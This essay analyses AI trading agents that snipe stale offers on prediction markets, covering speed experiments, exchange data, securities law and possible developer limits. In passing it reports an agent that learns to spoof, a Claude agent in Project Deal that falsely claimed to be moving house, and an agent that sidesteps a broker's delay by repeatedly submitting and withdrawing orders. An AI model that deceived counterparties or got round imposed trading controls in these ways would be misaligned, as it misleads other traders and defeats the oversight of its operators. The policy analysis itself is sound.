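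Peng and colleagues call this a speed trap. A fast seller that hasn't found a buyer lowers its price every second, so the students only had to wait for a better price. A seller that acts every five seconds lowers its price more slowly, so its buyers have to raise their bids. The fast algorithm's fault was its poor bargaining rule, and its speed made it repeat the same mistake five times as often.

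In this experiment, speed accounted for less of the loss among people than among the algorithms. Against fast buyers, people lost at most about a fifth of a buyer's usual profit, and only until they had learned how the market worked. Even that loss may not be purely an effect of speed, because the fast version also reacted to offers that nobody accepted, while the slow version ignored them. More importantly, no news arrived during the rounds and nobody's values changed, so offers could not go stale. The experiment therefore tests quick bargaining but not sniping.

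Older experiments, some of which Peng and colleagues summarise, fit this distinction fairly well. Das and others found in 2001 that quick algorithms out-earned people in a market much like the balanced one. In 2007 Gjerstad tested a cleverer algorithm, whose patient version did best and whose impatient version did about as well as people. *TOO FAST TOO FURIOUS* (Cartlidge, Szostek and colleagues, 2012) found that when algorithms in a mixed market were slowed down, prices settled closer to the level at which supply meets demand and fewer gains from trade were lost. In 2023 Angerer and others gave traders two markets for the same asset, where prices could drift apart. Faster algorithms were better at profiting from the difference, and prices stayed closer together.

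That last experiment most resembles the agent's trade with Ruth. The first trader to reach someone else's visible mistake takes the profit without bargaining, but being in a hurry is a weakness when two sides have to agree on a price. An AI agent does both kinds of trading, which may be one reason frequent trading hasn't been reliably profitable in the live contests.

### Profit and loss on prediction markets

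In real markets, people who trade a little lose money to people who trade a lot. The best figures come from Kalshi's first month of election contracts, October 4 to November 5, 2024. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) uses anonymised records provided by the exchange and groups customers by number of trades. Returns are profit after fees, divided by the amount traded.

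| Trades made | Share of customers | Share of volume | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

Someone who makes thousands of trades in a month is either glued to the screen or using a program, so it is tempting to read the table as a league table of speed. The first row shows why that would be a mistake. People who traded once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris in the two main presidential contracts. They had no second trade in which to sell, so they held on until the result. Every dollar on Harris was lost. A dollar on Donald Trump, at a price of about 60 cents, paid back about $1.67. The group's return should therefore have been about

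0.274 ÷ 0.60 − 1 = −54%.

That is nearly the whole of the 55.9% loss. If Harris had won, the same bets at about 40 cents would have returned

0.726 ÷ 0.40 − 1 = +82%.

Speed explains almost none of these customers' loss. They backed the candidate who lost, perhaps because they wanted her to win or because people tend to overpay for the outsider in a race.

The middle rows are harder to explain. Customers with between 2 and 100 trades leaned slightly towards Trump and still lost more than nine cents on each dollar they traded. Some of that loss came from fees and the spread, and some from buying high and selling low. Sniping may have added to it, but Crane and Strumpf didn't measure reaction times, so the table doesn't show how much.

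It does give some idea of how the heaviest traders earned their money. Traders who held substantial positions on both sides of the contract, as a market maker would, accounted for 92% of the most active group's volume. Their 1.5% may well be mostly spread, which casual customers would have paid to a slow market maker too. The active traders who picked one side did very well, but they had mostly picked Trump, and one election isn't enough to tell good judgement from luck.

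People quote a second figure as evidence that bots are draining Polymarket. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) estimated that traders made $39.6 million of arbitrage profit there on markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. The profit came from inconsistent prices on related contracts. For example, suppose "yes" contracts on the three candidates in an election cost $0.45, $0.30 and $0.20. One of the three has to win, so a trader who buys all three contracts pays $0.95 and is certain to collect $1. Other versions involve buying "no" on every candidate, or buying "yes" and "no" on the same question for less than a dollar in total.

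| Source of profit | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" on one question | $10.6 million |
| "No" on several outcomes of one event | $17.3 million |
| "Yes" on several outcomes of one event | $11.7 million |
| Related events, such as a winner and a winning margin | $0.1 million |

The ten most successful accounts made about $8.2 million, roughly a fifth of the total. The top one made $2 million from 4,049 transactions, or about $500 each. Accounts this busy are probably automated, but a program can make money by trading all day without being especially fast.

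The researchers treated purchases up to about an hour apart as parts of one arbitrage, because a trader often has to wait for some of the orders to fill. The $39.6 million total therefore includes both gaps that a bot closed instantly and gaps that stayed open for minutes. The study gives no way to estimate how much of the total depended on speed, which could be anything from none to all of it.

One trade shows how little speed may have to do with sellers' losses. An account made $58,983 by buying both "yes" and "no" on one question for less than two cents each, although the two contracts together were certain to pay a dollar. A five-second delay on every bot would only have changed who collected the money, unless the sellers had noticed their mistake in those five seconds. Sellers who never notice lose because of inattention, and speed is the cause only when they notice but act just too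 late.

The sum is small compared with Polymarket's trading, which passed $3.7 billion on the 2024 elections alone, so arbitrage took at most about 1% of the year's volume. That is still hundreds of times the rate at which racing firms profited in London, which fits the idea that thin, new markets have more mistakes. But the sum isn't an estimate of how much people on Polymarket lose to sniping, which could be far higher or far lower. Saguillo and colleagues counted only trades in which the buyer assembled a set of contracts with a guaranteed profit. An agent that buys Ruth's hundred contracts for $52 and holds them hasn't assembled such a set, so the total would not include her $8.

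## What the law forbids and what it permits

If Ruth sued the agent's principal for her $8, she would almost certainly lose. In *Laidlaw v. Organ*, the Supreme Court declined to make a buyer share news with a seller, and US securities law has since imposed that duty mainly on people in a position of trust. The agent held no such position, and it told Ruth nothing false.

The law doesn't settle whether a developer should let its agents snipe. Judges and prosecutors need rules that people can understand in advance, because breaking one can lead to a fine or a prison sentence. A developer that makes its agents wait five seconds punishes nobody and can change the delay next month. Customers can still object to a company withholding a profit that elected lawmakers have left legal. That objection is stronger where lawmakers have considered a practice and allowed it than where they have hardly considered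 it, so it helps to know why each kind of fast trading is legal.

### The elements of front-running

FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, has banned front-running of large trades since 1987. Its current rule is *5270. Front Running of Block Transactions*. The closest European equivalent, the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation (2024), treats front-running as a form of insider dealing.

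| Element | FINRA's rule | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| An order | An imminent block trade, usually 10,000 shares or more | Any pending order that would probably move the price significantly if people knew about it |
| Knowledge of it | Important information that isn't public | Precise information from a client, or from managing a fund or a firm's own account |
| A duty | Binds FINRA's member firms and their staff | Binds anyone who has the information through their work, or who knows or ought to know what it is |
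| Trading ahead | Trading for themselves, for an account they control or for a customer they have tipped off | Using the information to buy, sell, or change an existing order |

Under both sets of rules, traders with such information have to show that their trades were unrelated to it. A US broker may still buy ahead of a customer to fill that customer's order if it keeps the harm small and the customer consents. A customer who never answers a letter explaining the practice can count as consenting. The pension fund's order for 300 contracts in the first example would be too small to count as a block, but FINRA notes that front-running smaller orders may break its other rules.

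FindKnowDo's *FINRA Suspends Broker for Sharing Block Trade Information* describes a broker who told some customers about coming block trades. Those customers placed 111 orders ahead of those trades. The broker earned $127,549 in commissions, and eleven institutional customers lost about $71,000 through worse prices. FINRA suspended the broker for 18 months.

The EU has widened its definition of inside information about pending orders, which used to cover only people whose job was to execute orders. The British version, still titled *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), keeps the older wording. An analyst who helps run a fund and buys ahead of the fund's own order fits the EU clause exactly, but a prosecutor in Britain might have to rely on the general definition of inside information.

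Trading agents create a new place for this kind of information to leak from. When a customer tells an agent to buy 50,000 shares if the price falls below $20, both the broker and the company that runs the model may hold that instruction. An employee of either who traded on it would be front-running in the ordinary sense. But a model developer isn't normally a FINRA member, so the FINRA rule wouldn't reach its staff, although laws against fraud might. The EU rule probably would reach them, because it covers information that people obtain through their work.

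### Testing the agent's trades

FINRA's rule covers securities and instruments linked to them, so it wouldn't apply to Ruth's prediction contract. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates such contracts when they trade on an exchange like Kalshi. The table below therefore shows the first section's trades as if they were in shares.

| What the agent does | How it knows of the other order | Does it trade ahead of that order? | Front-running? |
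|---|---|---|---|
| Takes Ruth's offer after an announcement | Ruth has displayed it to everyone | No, it trades with it | No |
| Takes her offer after an hour of research | Ruth has displayed it to everyone | No, it trades with it | No |
| Cancels its own offer after an announcement | There is no other order | No | No |
| Infers a fund's order from its first purchase | It guesses from public trades | Yes | Usually not |
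| Uses an order that the fund gave to its broker | In confidence | Yes | Yes |

In Ruth's case, the only message that the agent got ahead of was her cancellation, and it knew nothing about that.

The last two rows cost the fund the same $6, but the law separates them by where the information came from, much as Angel and McCabe do. Trading firms that belong to FINRA face a complication. Under the rule, information about a block trade doesn't become public until somebody has completed and reported the whole trade, so a firm that spots the first part of an order has an idea about something that is not yet officially public. But a firm breaks the rule only if it also knows that the parties have agreed the main terms or are about to, and a guess based on a public trade is not knowledge of that. A firm whose brokerage desk had passed on the order could not use this defence.

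Order anticipation can also turn into market manipulation. The EU regulation forbids orders that create a false signal, and gives the example of entering orders to start or worsen a trend. An agent that detects the fund's buying and takes the remaining offers complies with this rule, but it breaks the rule if it also posts bids it doesn't want filled to frighten the fund into paying more. The same article bans quote stuffing, because it covers orders that disrupt or delay the exchange's systems or overload the order book.

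US and EU law differ on the agent that Wellman worries about, which learns to spoof without being told to. US spoofing law requires an intention to cancel the order before it trades, so prosecutors have to find somebody who had that intention. The main EU definition covers any order that gives, or is likely to give, a misleading signal, unless the trader can show a legitimate reason and an accepted market practice. The agent's principal could break the EU rule without meaning to deceive anyone.

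### When news becomes public

Sniping on news is legal only if the news is already public. To explain what counts as public, UK regulators have used the example of a train passenger who sees a factory on fire, phones a broker and sells shares in the company that owns it. The passenger is using public information, because anyone on the train could have seen the fire. Under the same approach, information obtained through analysis can be public even if only people with unusual resources or expertise could do the analysis.

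Similarly, under the preamble to the European Union's regulation, research based on public data isn't in itself inside information. An agent may therefore read the forty-page ruling in twenty seconds and trade while Ruth is on page two.

Company insiders have to wait longer than other traders before acting on news. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), a US appeals court held that a director had moved too soon when he phoned his broker minutes after his company announced a large ore discovery to reporters, because the news hadn't yet reached the public over the main financial wire. The court added that when news is hard to turn into a trading decision, insiders may not use their head start in evaluating it.

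The law recognises that people need time to take in an announcement, but it bars only insiders from trading during that time. An agent that trades on the ruling has much the same advantage as the director, because both can evaluate the news before others have absorbed it. The director, however, had a duty to the shareholders he was buying from, and the agent has no duty to Ruth. People troubled by her loss will think the similar advantage matters more than the missing duty, but no court has extended the rule to agents like this one.

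The EU preamble also warns that information in a report the market routinely waits for can count as inside information before publication, even if the report's author used only public data.

### Two seconds for sale

The University of Michigan's survey of consumer sentiment regularly moves share prices. The news company Thomson Reuters paid the university more than $1 million a year for the right to distribute it first, according to *The challenge of cracking down on ‘insider trading lite’* (Parloff, 2013). On release days, customers with fast trading machines got the results at 9:54:58, ordinary subscribers at 9:55:00, and the public at 10:00.

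Those two seconds of early access cost $5,000 a month, plus $1,025 for the connection, or about $2,800 per release, with one every other Friday. *Early peek advantage* (Hu, Pan and Wang, 2017) examines how the buyers traded S&P 500 futures. Trading jumped to 2,855 contracts in the first second, against an average of 87 per second on days without news. When the survey was worse than forecasters expected, prices fell by about 0.1% in that second, so a firm that sold $3 million of futures at the old price would have covered its fee for that release. Most of the price move happened in less than 200 milliseconds.

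Parloff explains why none of this broke federal insider-trading law. That law grew out of a ban on fraud, and trading on better information isn't fraud unless the trader violates a duty to somebody. Thomson Reuters had bought the data, and the university was free to sell its own research. A Thomson Reuters employee who secretly traded on the results before their release would have been guilty, because employees owe their employer a duty.

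New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, instead used the Martin Act, a state law that lets the attorney general act against unfair practices in securities markets without proving intent to defraud. In July 2013, Thomson Reuters agreed to stop the two-second release while the investigation continued. Schneiderman's office announced that the change removed an unfair advantage and that the state would not tolerate unfair timing advantages "for high-frequency traders and others". Bloomberg took over the contract in 2014, and the early access ended for good. A university spokesperson told the Ann Arbor Observer, for its article *Insider Trading 2.0*, that there had been no official action over the early release. The investigation ended the practice without a court deciding whether it was illegal.

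Parloff thought the attorney general would struggle to explain why a 302-second head start was unfair when a 300-second one was acceptable. His best guess was that the difference was disclosure. Traders widely knew about the 300 seconds, but Thomson Reuters mentioned the extra two seconds only behind a link on a product page.

The agent's head start over Ruth was 3.7 seconds, nearly twice the one Thomson Reuters sold, but everyone received the two o'clock announcement at the same moment. Thomson Reuters could end its customers' advantage by sending the survey to all subscribers at once, whereas no publisher can make people read as fast as machines. This is a good reason for a regulator to begin with publishers, though it doesn't reduce Ruth's loss.

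Researchers also dispute whether the early release hurt slower investors. Hu and colleagues found that prices had fully adjusted by 9:55:00, so ordinary subscribers traded at correct prices. After the practice ended, prices kept drifting for several seconds after each release. They conclude that letting a few fast traders compete among themselves first may have helped everyone else. But this assumes that ordinary investors knew about the two seconds and stayed out of the market during them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied individual shares on Nasdaq and found that traders who took standing offers in the two seconds made substantial profits. Someone in Ruth's position who had posted one of those offers would have lost to a trader with news she couldn't yet have seen.

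### Twelve seconds on Ethereum

A recent case involved two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, and a trap for trading bots. On the Ethereum blockchain, some bots watch for other people's pending purchases, buy the same coin first and resell it once those purchases have raised the price. Computers called validators add the transactions to the public record in a particular order.

Prosecutors said that in April 2023 the brothers posted pending purchases as bait. Once the bots had committed to buying first, the brothers exploited a flaw in MEV-Boost, a program that most validators use, to change the transactions that followed, and sold to the bots instead of buying. They made about $25 million in 12 seconds. The US government charged them with wire fraud and related crimes in May 2024. After a three-week trial, the jury could not agree on a verdict (Bloomberg Law, *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud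 Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict*, 2025).

Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers on November 16, 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that Clarke found no evidence that they had made a material misrepresentation. She also noted that they hadn't traded on a regulated market with rules against such conduct. The acquittal probably ends the criminal case, since the Supreme Court held in 1977 that prosecutors can't appeal when a judge acquits after a jury deadlocks.

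The brothers' lawyers had pointed to another acquittal, according to DL News' *Court dispatch*. A trader named Eisenberg had borrowed millions of dollars from the crypto service Mango Markets against almost worthless collateral. The judge acquitted him of fraud partly because the service had no terms forbidding what he did. The lawyers argued that Ethereum and MEV-Boost have no terms of service either.

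If tricking bots out of $25 million wasn't fraud, sniping Ruth isn't either. But the rulings make an exchange's rules more important. A trader who exploits a flaw where no rule forbids it has a defence that may not be available on an exchange with clear terms. An agent that found a way around Kraken's 20-millisecond delay would be in a weaker legal position than the brothers.

Clarke limited the decision to whether the evidence could support the charges, "not whether the Peraire-Buenos' conduct was right or moral". The acquittal therefore does not show that such trading is acceptable.

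### No right to a stale quote

The law doesn't guarantee that fast traders can keep sniping, either. Citadel Securities, a leading high-frequency trading firm, has twice gone to court to stop the exchange IEX from protecting standing offers and lost both times.

In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the exchange IEX introduce a new kind of standing offer. When a formula predicts that the market price is about to change, IEX moves the offer to a safer price during its usual delay. Citadel asked the D.C. Circuit to overturn the approval, and the New York Stock Exchange, which sells fast connections to traders, filed a brief supporting Citadel (*Citadel Securities LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, 2022).

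The court upheld the SEC's approval in July 2022. According to Justia's *Citadel Securities LLC v. SEC* (2022), firms like Citadel could seek an advantage through technology and clever strategies. That was not at issue, and IEX could also offer its customers protection from those firms.

In May, the Eleventh Circuit (2026) rejected Citadel's next challenge, which was to IEX's plan to use a similar system for options. Citadel had argued that IEX was solving a problem that didn't exist and that the system was unfairly discriminatory and anticompetitive. Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* reports that the court found substantial evidence for the SEC's view that latency arbitrage harms the options market. The SEC had acknowledged that the system would benefit some market makers more than other traders.

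The three judges were unanimous, but Yale Journal on Regulation's *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed* points out that they deferred to the SEC on whether the problem existed and whether the solution worked. The ruling is therefore better evidence of what regulators are allowed to do than of how much harm sniping causes. It is also the closest thing the US has in 2026 to an official position on speed profits. The SEC told a court that these profits do damage, and it responded by approving an exchange's rule, which left fast traders free to trade elsewhere.

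Neither ruling covers limits that a developer or broker builds into its own agent. A developer doesn't need SEC approval to make its software wait. A US broker has to be more careful, because it has a duty to seek the best reasonably available terms for customers' orders. If it held back an order for five seconds and the price got worse, a customer who hadn't agreed to the wait could complain.

### What Congress did about ticket bots

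Concert tickets are the best-known example of lawmakers acting against automated buyers. Software can buy every available ticket online before most fans have loaded the page, and its owners then resell the tickets at a profit. Congress responded with the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, usually called the BOTS Act.

The BOTS Act bans getting around the technical controls that a ticket seller uses to enforce its purchase limits or its rules about who buys first. It also bans reselling tickets that the reseller knows, or should know, were obtained that way. It doesn't ban buying tickets with a bot that doesn't get around those controls. The act applies to events at venues that hold more than 200 people, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states enforce it.

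The FTC brought its first cases in 2021, against three New York ticket brokers. It said they had used software and hundreds of false accounts to get past the sellers' checks and buy tens of thousands of tickets. The penalties came to more than $31 million, though the brokers had to pay only about $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest.

Ruth's case differs from ticket buying by bots because her exchange chose to let the first order win, and the agent followed that rule. A band that prices tickets below what the richest fans would pay, with a limit of four each, has decided to share them out by some method other than price, and a bot defeats that decision. If the exchange adopted a delay or a batch auction and an agent found a way around it, the two cases would be much closer.

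The BOTS Act therefore supports those who want the exchange to decide whether to limit speed. It suggests that a legislature can back a seller's choice with penalties without defining how fast is too fast. It gives less support to people who want agents to hold back even where the exchange lets traders compete on speed. The absence of a similar law for markets doesn't show that Congress approves of sniping. Congress may hear fewer complaints about it than about tickets, because most people who lose a few dollars to a faster trader never find out.

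### Rules for algorithmic trading

The EU regulates algorithmic trading through the MiFID II directive, in force since 2018, and Britain largely kept those rules after leaving the EU. Algorithmic trading means that a computer decides things such as whether or when to place an order, at what price, or for how many shares, with little or no human involvement. An agent that trades on its own clearly fits this definition, while one that asks its owner to approve each trade probably doesn't, depending on how much the owner really decides.

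Investment firms and members of exchanges must have systems that can handle heavy trading, set limits on orders and prevent mistaken ones. They must test and monitor their algorithms and tell regulators that they use them. High-frequency firms must also keep detailed records of every order and cancellation. These rules are meant to stop faulty programs from disrupting the market, and they don't require anyone to wait before trading on news.

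People who trade their own savings through a broker generally don't count as investment firms. They can lose that exemption if they connect directly to an exchange or use high-frequency techniques. Trading counts as high-frequency only if it uses equipment designed to reduce delays and averages at least two messages a second in one share over the trading day, or more than 61,000 messages in an eight-and-a-half-hour day. An agent that acts every five minutes sends about a hundred.

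The broker has to comply instead. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer whom Adoni interviewed, thinks the existing rules could cover some arrangements in which an agent may set the price, quantity or timing of trades. Aristidou notes that the EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents and doesn't treat algorithmic trading as a high-risk use of AI. In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority issued a briefing to supervisors on AI-based trading systems, but Adoni thinks neither the briefing nor the act has caught up with agents. Changes to the Market Abuse Regulation that took effect in June 2026 did not alter the definition of inside information or the ban on insider dealing, according to A&O Shearman's *EU MAR has moved on*.

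British officials have said more about agents, mostly about safety and responsibility. Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor, worries about herding, because agents can copy each other and act in unison faster than any earlier system. Nikhil Rathi, who runs the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), wants investors to understand the agents they use, and he wants the right level of human oversight and clear accountability for the results, according to Damian Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith. Rathi's call for oversight doesn't fit easily with Breeden's doubts about human review. The FCA's Mills Review, published in July, examined how AI could steer people's financial choices but didn't directly discuss trading agents.

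Britain's Consumer Duty could matter for Ruth. It requires financial firms to deliver good outcomes for their retail customers, and Carolan expects brokers to have to ask whether supporting agents does so. Carolan is thinking of customers who use agents, but if a broker serves both Ruth and the owner of the agent that sniped her, it presumably owes her the duty too. The broker might meet it by warning her before she leaves an offer standing, which would cost it very little.

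### Who answers for the agent

If an agent trades badly or breaks a rule, the customer is the first to bear responsibility. Robinhood told Adoni that customers are "solely responsible" for how their agents are built and what the agents do. Sophie Gerber, who runs the Australian compliance company TRAction, says that someone who lets an agent trade is as responsible as if they had placed the orders themselves. She adds that the trades are very unlikely to be invalid under brokers' usual terms.

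That seems fair when a customer has written the agent's instructions and chosen its model. It seems less fair for the agents that Robinhood announced for its own app in September, a month after the statement, because the customer supplies little more than the instructions. Aristidou expects responsibility to follow control and the ability to prevent harm, which would shift more of it to the broker in such cases. Carolan raises a milder form of this concern, asking whether a broker implies approval of a particular agent by supporting it.

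Brokers also have duties that a customer agreement can't remove. Under the EU regulation, firms that arrange or execute trades must have systems to detect suspicious orders and must report them. Aristidou says that "The AI did it" is no defence to poor surveillance. Brokers that charge per trade also have a conflict of interest, because they earn more when customers trade more. Carolan points out that an agent that runs continuously will probably trade more often than a person with other commitments.

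The model's developer is the least likely to be liable. The preamble to the EU regulation says that its bans should also cover people who develop software with a trader to facilitate market abuse. That describes someone who writes a spoofing program for a client, but probably not a company whose general-purpose model started spoofing on its own while following an innocent instruction, even though that company may have been best placed to prevent it.

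An FCA official has suggested a "know your agent" check, modelled on the identity checks that banks run on customers. The suggestion appeared in a paper on payments. According to Carolan, firms would ask whom the agent acts for, what it may do, how that authority is documented, what records exist of its actions and who is liable. The answers would help a court dealing with a rogue agent, but they wouldn't help Ruth, because her buyer could answer every question correctly and still keep the $8.

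## How a limit could be written

Anyone who wants agents to leave offers like Ruth's alone needs a rule that customers can read, agents can follow and outsiders can check. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models Robinhood offers in its app, have each published a document on how their models should behave. Both documents discuss people outside the conversation, though only in general terms.

### What developers and brokers have published

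Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. It distinguishes Claude's principals, whose instructions Claude acts on, from other people, whose interests Claude should still take into account. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party but should not represent their interests. Ruth can therefore expect the agent not to lie to her, but she can't expect it to pass up a good price. The passage doesn't cover how quickly Claude may act, and it is written for conversations, whereas Ruth and the agent never talk to each other.

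In Project Deal, Anthropic found that Opus agents sold goods for an average of $24.18 to buyers with Haiku agents and $18.63 to buyers with Opus agents. Claude's duty to be considerate would not have closed that gap, because a seller's agent is supposed to get a good price. Anthropic concluded that legal and policy frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet".

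Anthropic's constitution for Claude is stricter on honesty. It says Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. That ought to rule out spoofing, even by an agent that learned to spoof without being told to. The rule doesn't cover sniping, which deceives nobody.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) was the company's public description of how its models should behave until OpenAI published a new edition in October 2026. The 2025 edition tells models to consider what third parties would plausibly want when interpreting instructions, and to favour methods that cause them little disruption. Taking Ruth's $8 is hardly a disruption in that sense, because the agent's owner set out to gain that $8. The edition also forbids models from pursuing goals of their own or acting as enforcers of morality. An agent that spared Ruth because it thought sniping was unfair would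 probably have broken that rule. The guidance on side effects mentions speed only as something a user might want to trade off against cost and quality.

The new edition allows more room for judgement. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to handle situations their instructions don't address. One of the edition's five values is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of people affected and following relevant professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Professional norms may not help Ruth, because professional traders routinely race each other. Anagnou and Salge would say that this racing isn't a norm, but a model that looks at how trading firms behave could easily take it for one.

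Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI also moved its guidance on side effects from the root level, which users can't change, to the user level, which they can. So even if Ruth's loss did count as a side effect, an owner could tell the agent to ignore it.

Both companies also have usage policies, which bind their customers. A business that builds a product on Claude has to accept Anthropic's policy and take responsibility for how people use Claude there. Anthropic updated the policy in October 2026. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) lists weapons software, surveillance, election targeting and AI-controlled hardware among the areas where the rules became tighter, but not trading.

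Brokers' published rules, such as Robinhood's spending limit, mostly protect the agent's owner. OpenAI's controls for its always-on personal agents, called dots, have a similar purpose. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that the user sets and a separate check before a dot acts. A separate check could also protect outsiders by blocking a model's order before it reaches the market.

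### Rules or judgement

Anthropic generally prefers to give Claude good judgement instead of strict rules. Askell and Carlsmith make exceptions where mistakes are very serious, where judgement may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model.

An $8 loss isn't very costly, but sniping meets the other two conditions. An agent that reacts in 300 milliseconds is running code it prepared earlier, so no model is weighing Ruth's interests when the order goes out. And if Claude declined to snipe only when it judged the other trader vulnerable, owners would soon learn to tell it that everyone on the exchange was a professional.

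However, Askell and Carlsmith warn that teaching a model a narrow rule without explaining it can change how the model sees itself. Their example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help, which might teach it to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Similarly, a model trained to wait five seconds without knowing why might conclude that it should be half-hearted about its owner's interests. A check outside the model avoids this problem because it doesn't require changing the model's training.

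### Six candidate rules

The rules below are illustrations, not any company's policy. The profit rule uses speed-dependent profit, the part of an agent's profit that it would not have made if its orders had arrived some seconds later.

| Rule | What it prevents | What it costs the owner | How it misfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent accepts no offer within five seconds of a listed public release about the contract. | Sniping people who can cancel within five seconds | Profit from quick reactions | News that isn't on the list escapes |
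| The agent posts offers and never accepts one. | All sniping, and buying ahead of a fund's order | The ability to trade at once | Faster traders snipe the agent |
| The agent trades only on exchanges that clear in batches or delay takers. | Races won by milliseconds | Access to most markets | A 20-millisecond delay qualifies |
| The agent accepts no offer of 100 contracts or fewer that has stood unchanged for an hour. | Trading with people who have stopped watching | Many small bargains | Firms can imitate the protected offers |
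| No more than 5% of the agent's monthly profit is speed-dependent. | Sniping as a main business | Profit above the cap | An agent that earns more may snipe more |
| The agent identifies itself as an AI in every message to another trader. | Posing as a person | Almost nothing | Order books carry no messages |

**Waiting** protects only people who react before the wait ends. Suppose half of the people who have posted offers cancel within four seconds of a release, half of the rest within another four, and so on. A five-second wait would protect 58% of them, ten seconds 82% and thirty seconds more than 99%, if no other trader took their offers first. In the case of the forty-page ruling, a five-second wait would make no difference. A wait long enough to protect Ruth would remove most of the reward for having an agent read rulings, and Kronman's argument gives some reason to keep that reward.

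A broker could avoid having to define news by waiting five seconds before releasing any order that accepts an offer. But the agent could get around the delay by sending an order for Ruth's contracts every second and withdrawing each one just before its five seconds are up. When the announcement comes at two o'clock, the order it sent at 1:59:55.4 is due for release at 2:00:00.4, so the agent lets it through and beats Ruth by 3.6 seconds. To prevent this, the broker would have to ban withdrawals during the wait, which would leave the agent stuck with orders it no longer wanted.

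**Posting without accepting** is the easiest rule to check, because exchanges record which side of each trade posted the order. But it takes away profit that even critics of speed tend to defend. Suppose the agent has read the ruling and thinks the contract is worth $0.60, and the best offer is 300 contracts at $0.56. By accepting, it would make $12 on average. Under the rule, it has to bid, say, $0.55 and wait for a seller. Once other traders have read the ruling too, few will sell to the agent if it read the ruling correctly, but others will sell at once if it misread it, so an agent that only posts does most of its trading when it is wrong.

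**Choosing slower exchanges** relies on market rules to slow the agent, and most of those rules are too weak to help Ruth. Requiring a delay of at least four seconds would help her, but it would rule out Kraken, Polymarket's crypto contracts and even Crypto.com, which has a three-second wait, leaving the agent with very few places to trade.

**Avoiding amateurs** means guessing who they are. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 offers come from amateurs, and that the agent's test picks out 80% of those but also 20% of the professionals' offers. The agent would avoid 260 offers, only 80 of them from amateurs. Trading firms would also have a reason to post small offers and leave them unchanged, since agents wouldn't snipe them. Ruth might lose some ordinary sales, because agents would avoid her contracts at $0.52 even when there is no news and she wants a buyer. A predatory owner could also use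 the test to find forgotten offers.

**Capping speed-dependent profit** directly targets the conduct at issue, but the cap shouldn't be a percentage of the agent's total profit. An agent that made $1,000 in a month, including $40 from sniping five people like Ruth, would be under the limit at 4%, while one that made $200, including the same $40, would be well over it at 20%. The percentage is meaningless in a month when an agent loses money overall. A cap in dollars would be fairer, but small allowances add up. If each of Robinhood's 150,000 agent accounts used a $40 allowance, people on the other side of those trades would lose $6 million a month.

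**Identifying the agent as an AI** matters where traders talk to each other. In Project Deal, a Claude agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog excused a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a person online. A disclosure rule would cover that kind of invention, but Ruth would learn nothing from the disclosure.

### Hard cases

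The simplest limit would bar an agent from sending any message to an exchange within four seconds of the event that prompted it. Suppose the agent is the one offering 100 contracts at $0.52. It could not cancel the offer for four seconds after the announcement, so a faster trader would take it. The agent's owner would then be in Ruth's position, having lost $8 to a sniper. Slow traders would gain nothing, because the offer would be gone before any of them could click on it.

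A ban would also hurt people trying to limit their losses. Suppose the owner holds 1,000 shares worth $20 each and has told the agent to sell if the price drops to $19. If the price is falling by five cents a second in a crash, a four-second wait means selling at about $18.80, which costs the owner an extra $200.

The wait does help whoever was bidding $19, and it's fair to ask why the owner's loss should count for more than theirs. One reason is that the agent isn't acting on a known new value. Prices recovered quickly after the May 2010 crash, so people who bought from panicked sellers often did well. But after bad news, the same instruction could cause a slow bidder a real loss, so an exception for stop-loss orders needs to be narrow. It should cover only sales of what the owner already holds, at a price the owner chose before the news. If it also covered purchases, an owner could tell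 the agent to buy as soon as the price rose by a cent. The first sniper to take Ruth's offer would then trigger that agent, which would take the next stale offer.

If nearly all the offers in Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts come from bots, an agent that waits protects hardly anyone and leaves the profit to another bot. A rule that makes the agent wait five seconds after any news would also fail there, because the news is bitcoin's price, which changes all the time, so the agent could never accept an offer. A developer could limit the list of news to separate announcements, such as economic statistics, court rulings and company filings, and leave out continuous prices. The few people who post offers in the bitcoin contracts would then be unprotected, but a wait by one developer's agents would do little for them anyway.

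Some owners use an agent because they can't react as quickly as other people. Daniel, who types by moving his eyes, needs thirty seconds to place an order himself. With a five-second wait, his agent acts about as quickly as Ruth does by hand, which seems reasonable. A rule that no agent may be faster than its owner would hold him to thirty seconds, and so would a requirement that he approve each trade. The limit should therefore be based on an ordinary person's speed, not the owner's. Daniel also needs an agent that can cancel quickly more than most people do, because a sniper would have half a minute to take any offer he had to cancel himself.

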